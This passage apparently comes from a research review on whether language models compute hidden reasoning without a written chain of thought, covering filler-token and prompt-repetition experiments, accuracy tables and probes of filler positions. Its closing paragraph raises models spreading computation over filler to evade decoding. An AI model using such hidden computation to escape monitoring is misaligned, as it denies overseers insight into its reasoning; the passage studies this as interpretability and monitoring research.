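Researchers could gain more from the later layers being independent than from removing them. If each layer makes its own correction, researchers could describe the corrections separately, and a mistake in one description would not affect the others. Csordás and colleagues measured only how strongly layers influence each other and did not try to describe the corrections. The attribution graphs give little reason to expect a large gain from shorter chains alone, because their paths are already short and they still contain hundreds of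 nodes.

Low use of depth may also depend on how a model is trained. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and these did use more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers, and when the models were not trained to predict the question text. A future model could therefore perform longer chains of computation with the same number of layers.

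### Answers without written reasoning

Tests without a chain of thought measure what a model can do at a fixed depth, regardless of how it computes the answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations and on products of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. Where the provider allowed it, they also started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it had to give the result immediately. They repeated the test with the same filler, the numbers from 1 to 100, inserted before the answer to every problem.

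| Model | Nested arithmetic, without / with filler | Multiplication, without / with filler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 99.9% | 98.5% / 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% / 61.7% | 96.0% / 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% / 57.0% | 71.8% / 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% / 40.2% | 61.0% / 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% / 32.7% | 70.6% / 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% / 14.1% | 77.0% / 82.7% |
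| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% / 9.7% | 69.6% / 69.2% |

Most models did better at multiplication than at nested arithmetic. Multiplication looks harder to a person, but it consists largely of digit products that a model can compute in parallel, while each operation in nested arithmetic needs the result of the one inside it. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect at both, so at least one current model can do a chain of five to seven operations without visible steps.

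A low score may only mean that the prompt failed to bring out the model's full ability. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of the products right when the researchers used it through a provider and 90.6% when they ran it themselves. With lists of animals or colours as filler, its accuracy fell to almost zero because it stopped answering in the required format. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no solved examples raised it most when the prompt had ten.

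High scores from closed models are uncertain for a different reason. The researchers turned off the reasoning setting, but they could not control how each provider ran its model, so they use the results to compare each model with itself and not to rank models.

This caution is necessary for the largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic with filler. The model's provider does not let users begin its reply, and they warn that the score may come from a selected set of answers. If the published margins are standard errors, as they appear to be, the 3.1-point margin on the 91.7% score corresponds to about 80 answers, although the test has 1,000 problems.

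### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Adding filler tokens, such as dots, is the most direct way to increase total work in an existing model without increasing depth, because it adds positions but no layers. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so 100 dots add about 7.4 trillion operations with the weights.

Early tests found no benefit from filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without them on common benchmarks. Small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only after training on the intermediate steps of a task that suits parallel work. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports similar negative results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

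More capable models do benefit from filler text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that filler counting from 1 to 300 greatly improved performance on questions that combine two or three facts. Brauer and colleagues report that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18% to 34%. These models had no special training with filler.

Repeating the problem had a similar effect in Greenblatt's tests. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that when models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and worsened none. The model processes both copies in parallel, so the answer took no longer. Because each position can attend only to earlier text, repetition also lets the first words of the prompt take account of the question at its end when they appear again in the second copy. Some of the gain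 may therefore come from better information at each position rather than from extra work, which makes repetition a less clean experiment than a row of dots.

Brauer and colleagues tested filler on four tasks with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, another large open-weight model:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without / with filler | Kimi K2, without / with filler |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% / 72% | not reported |
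| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% / 24% | 27% / 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% / 70% | 69% / 75% |
| A system of equations | 31% / 61% | 18% / 36% |

Each row stands for hundreds of similar questions. Filler before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, so a distracting sequence can cancel part of the benefit.

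The system of equations is the most serial of the four tasks, yet it gained the most from extra parallel positions. DeepSeek V3 evidently has enough layers to solve it step by step, since it sometimes succeeds without filler. With 25 filler dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as before, but were spread over many positions. The extra positions may help because several of them can hold or recompute a value that a single position would often get wrong.

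### What happens at the filler positions

To test whether the model uses what it computes at the dots, Brauer and colleagues ran it on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They then replaced the cached keys and values at the dots of one question with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer moved from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and in 13% of the pairs it became the model's answer. The dots therefore held information about the particular question, and the model relied on it.

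In questions with two facts, the researchers could also locate each number. Replacing only the 12 positions where the logit lens could read the first number had 93% of the effect of replacing all 53. Replacing only the other 41 had little effect. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but their sum was missing, so the model had usually found the facts but failed to add them.

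Baherwani and colleagues found a case that this account can't explain. When they prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, the filler still improved accuracy on multiplication without solved examples. Those positions could not have computed anything about the question. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention, or moved the answer to a more favourable position. A gain from filler is therefore not enough to show hidden reasoning. Further training of the same model, by imitation or by reward, did not produce a lasting benefit from filler.

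Another of their experiments tested whether filler helps with a second, hidden task. Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but answer "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the other multiplications. But a product is odd exactly when both factors are, so the last digit of each factor is enough to decide. When the condition depended on the remainder after division by 3 or 7, Opus 4.5 rarely succeeded and filler made no significant difference.

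Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They collected the tokens that the logit lens ranked unusually high at the filler positions and gave the top 50 to a second language model, without the question or the answer. Among the examples that the original model had answered correctly, the second model's first two guesses contained the right values in 82% to 94% of cases. It succeeded partly because other words in the list gave context for the values. In the two-fact task with DeepSeek V3, the list often included names of chemical elements alongside the numbers, and without such words the rate fell from 82% to 36%.

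A list of these values does not by itself explain the pass. The method also reads only what the unembedding can turn into words or numbers, so it misses computation in the attention patterns and in other directions of the residual stream. The researchers chose tasks whose intermediate values have names, and neither model had any incentive to hide them. They leave open whether the method would work on a model trained to spread its computation over the filler to evade it.
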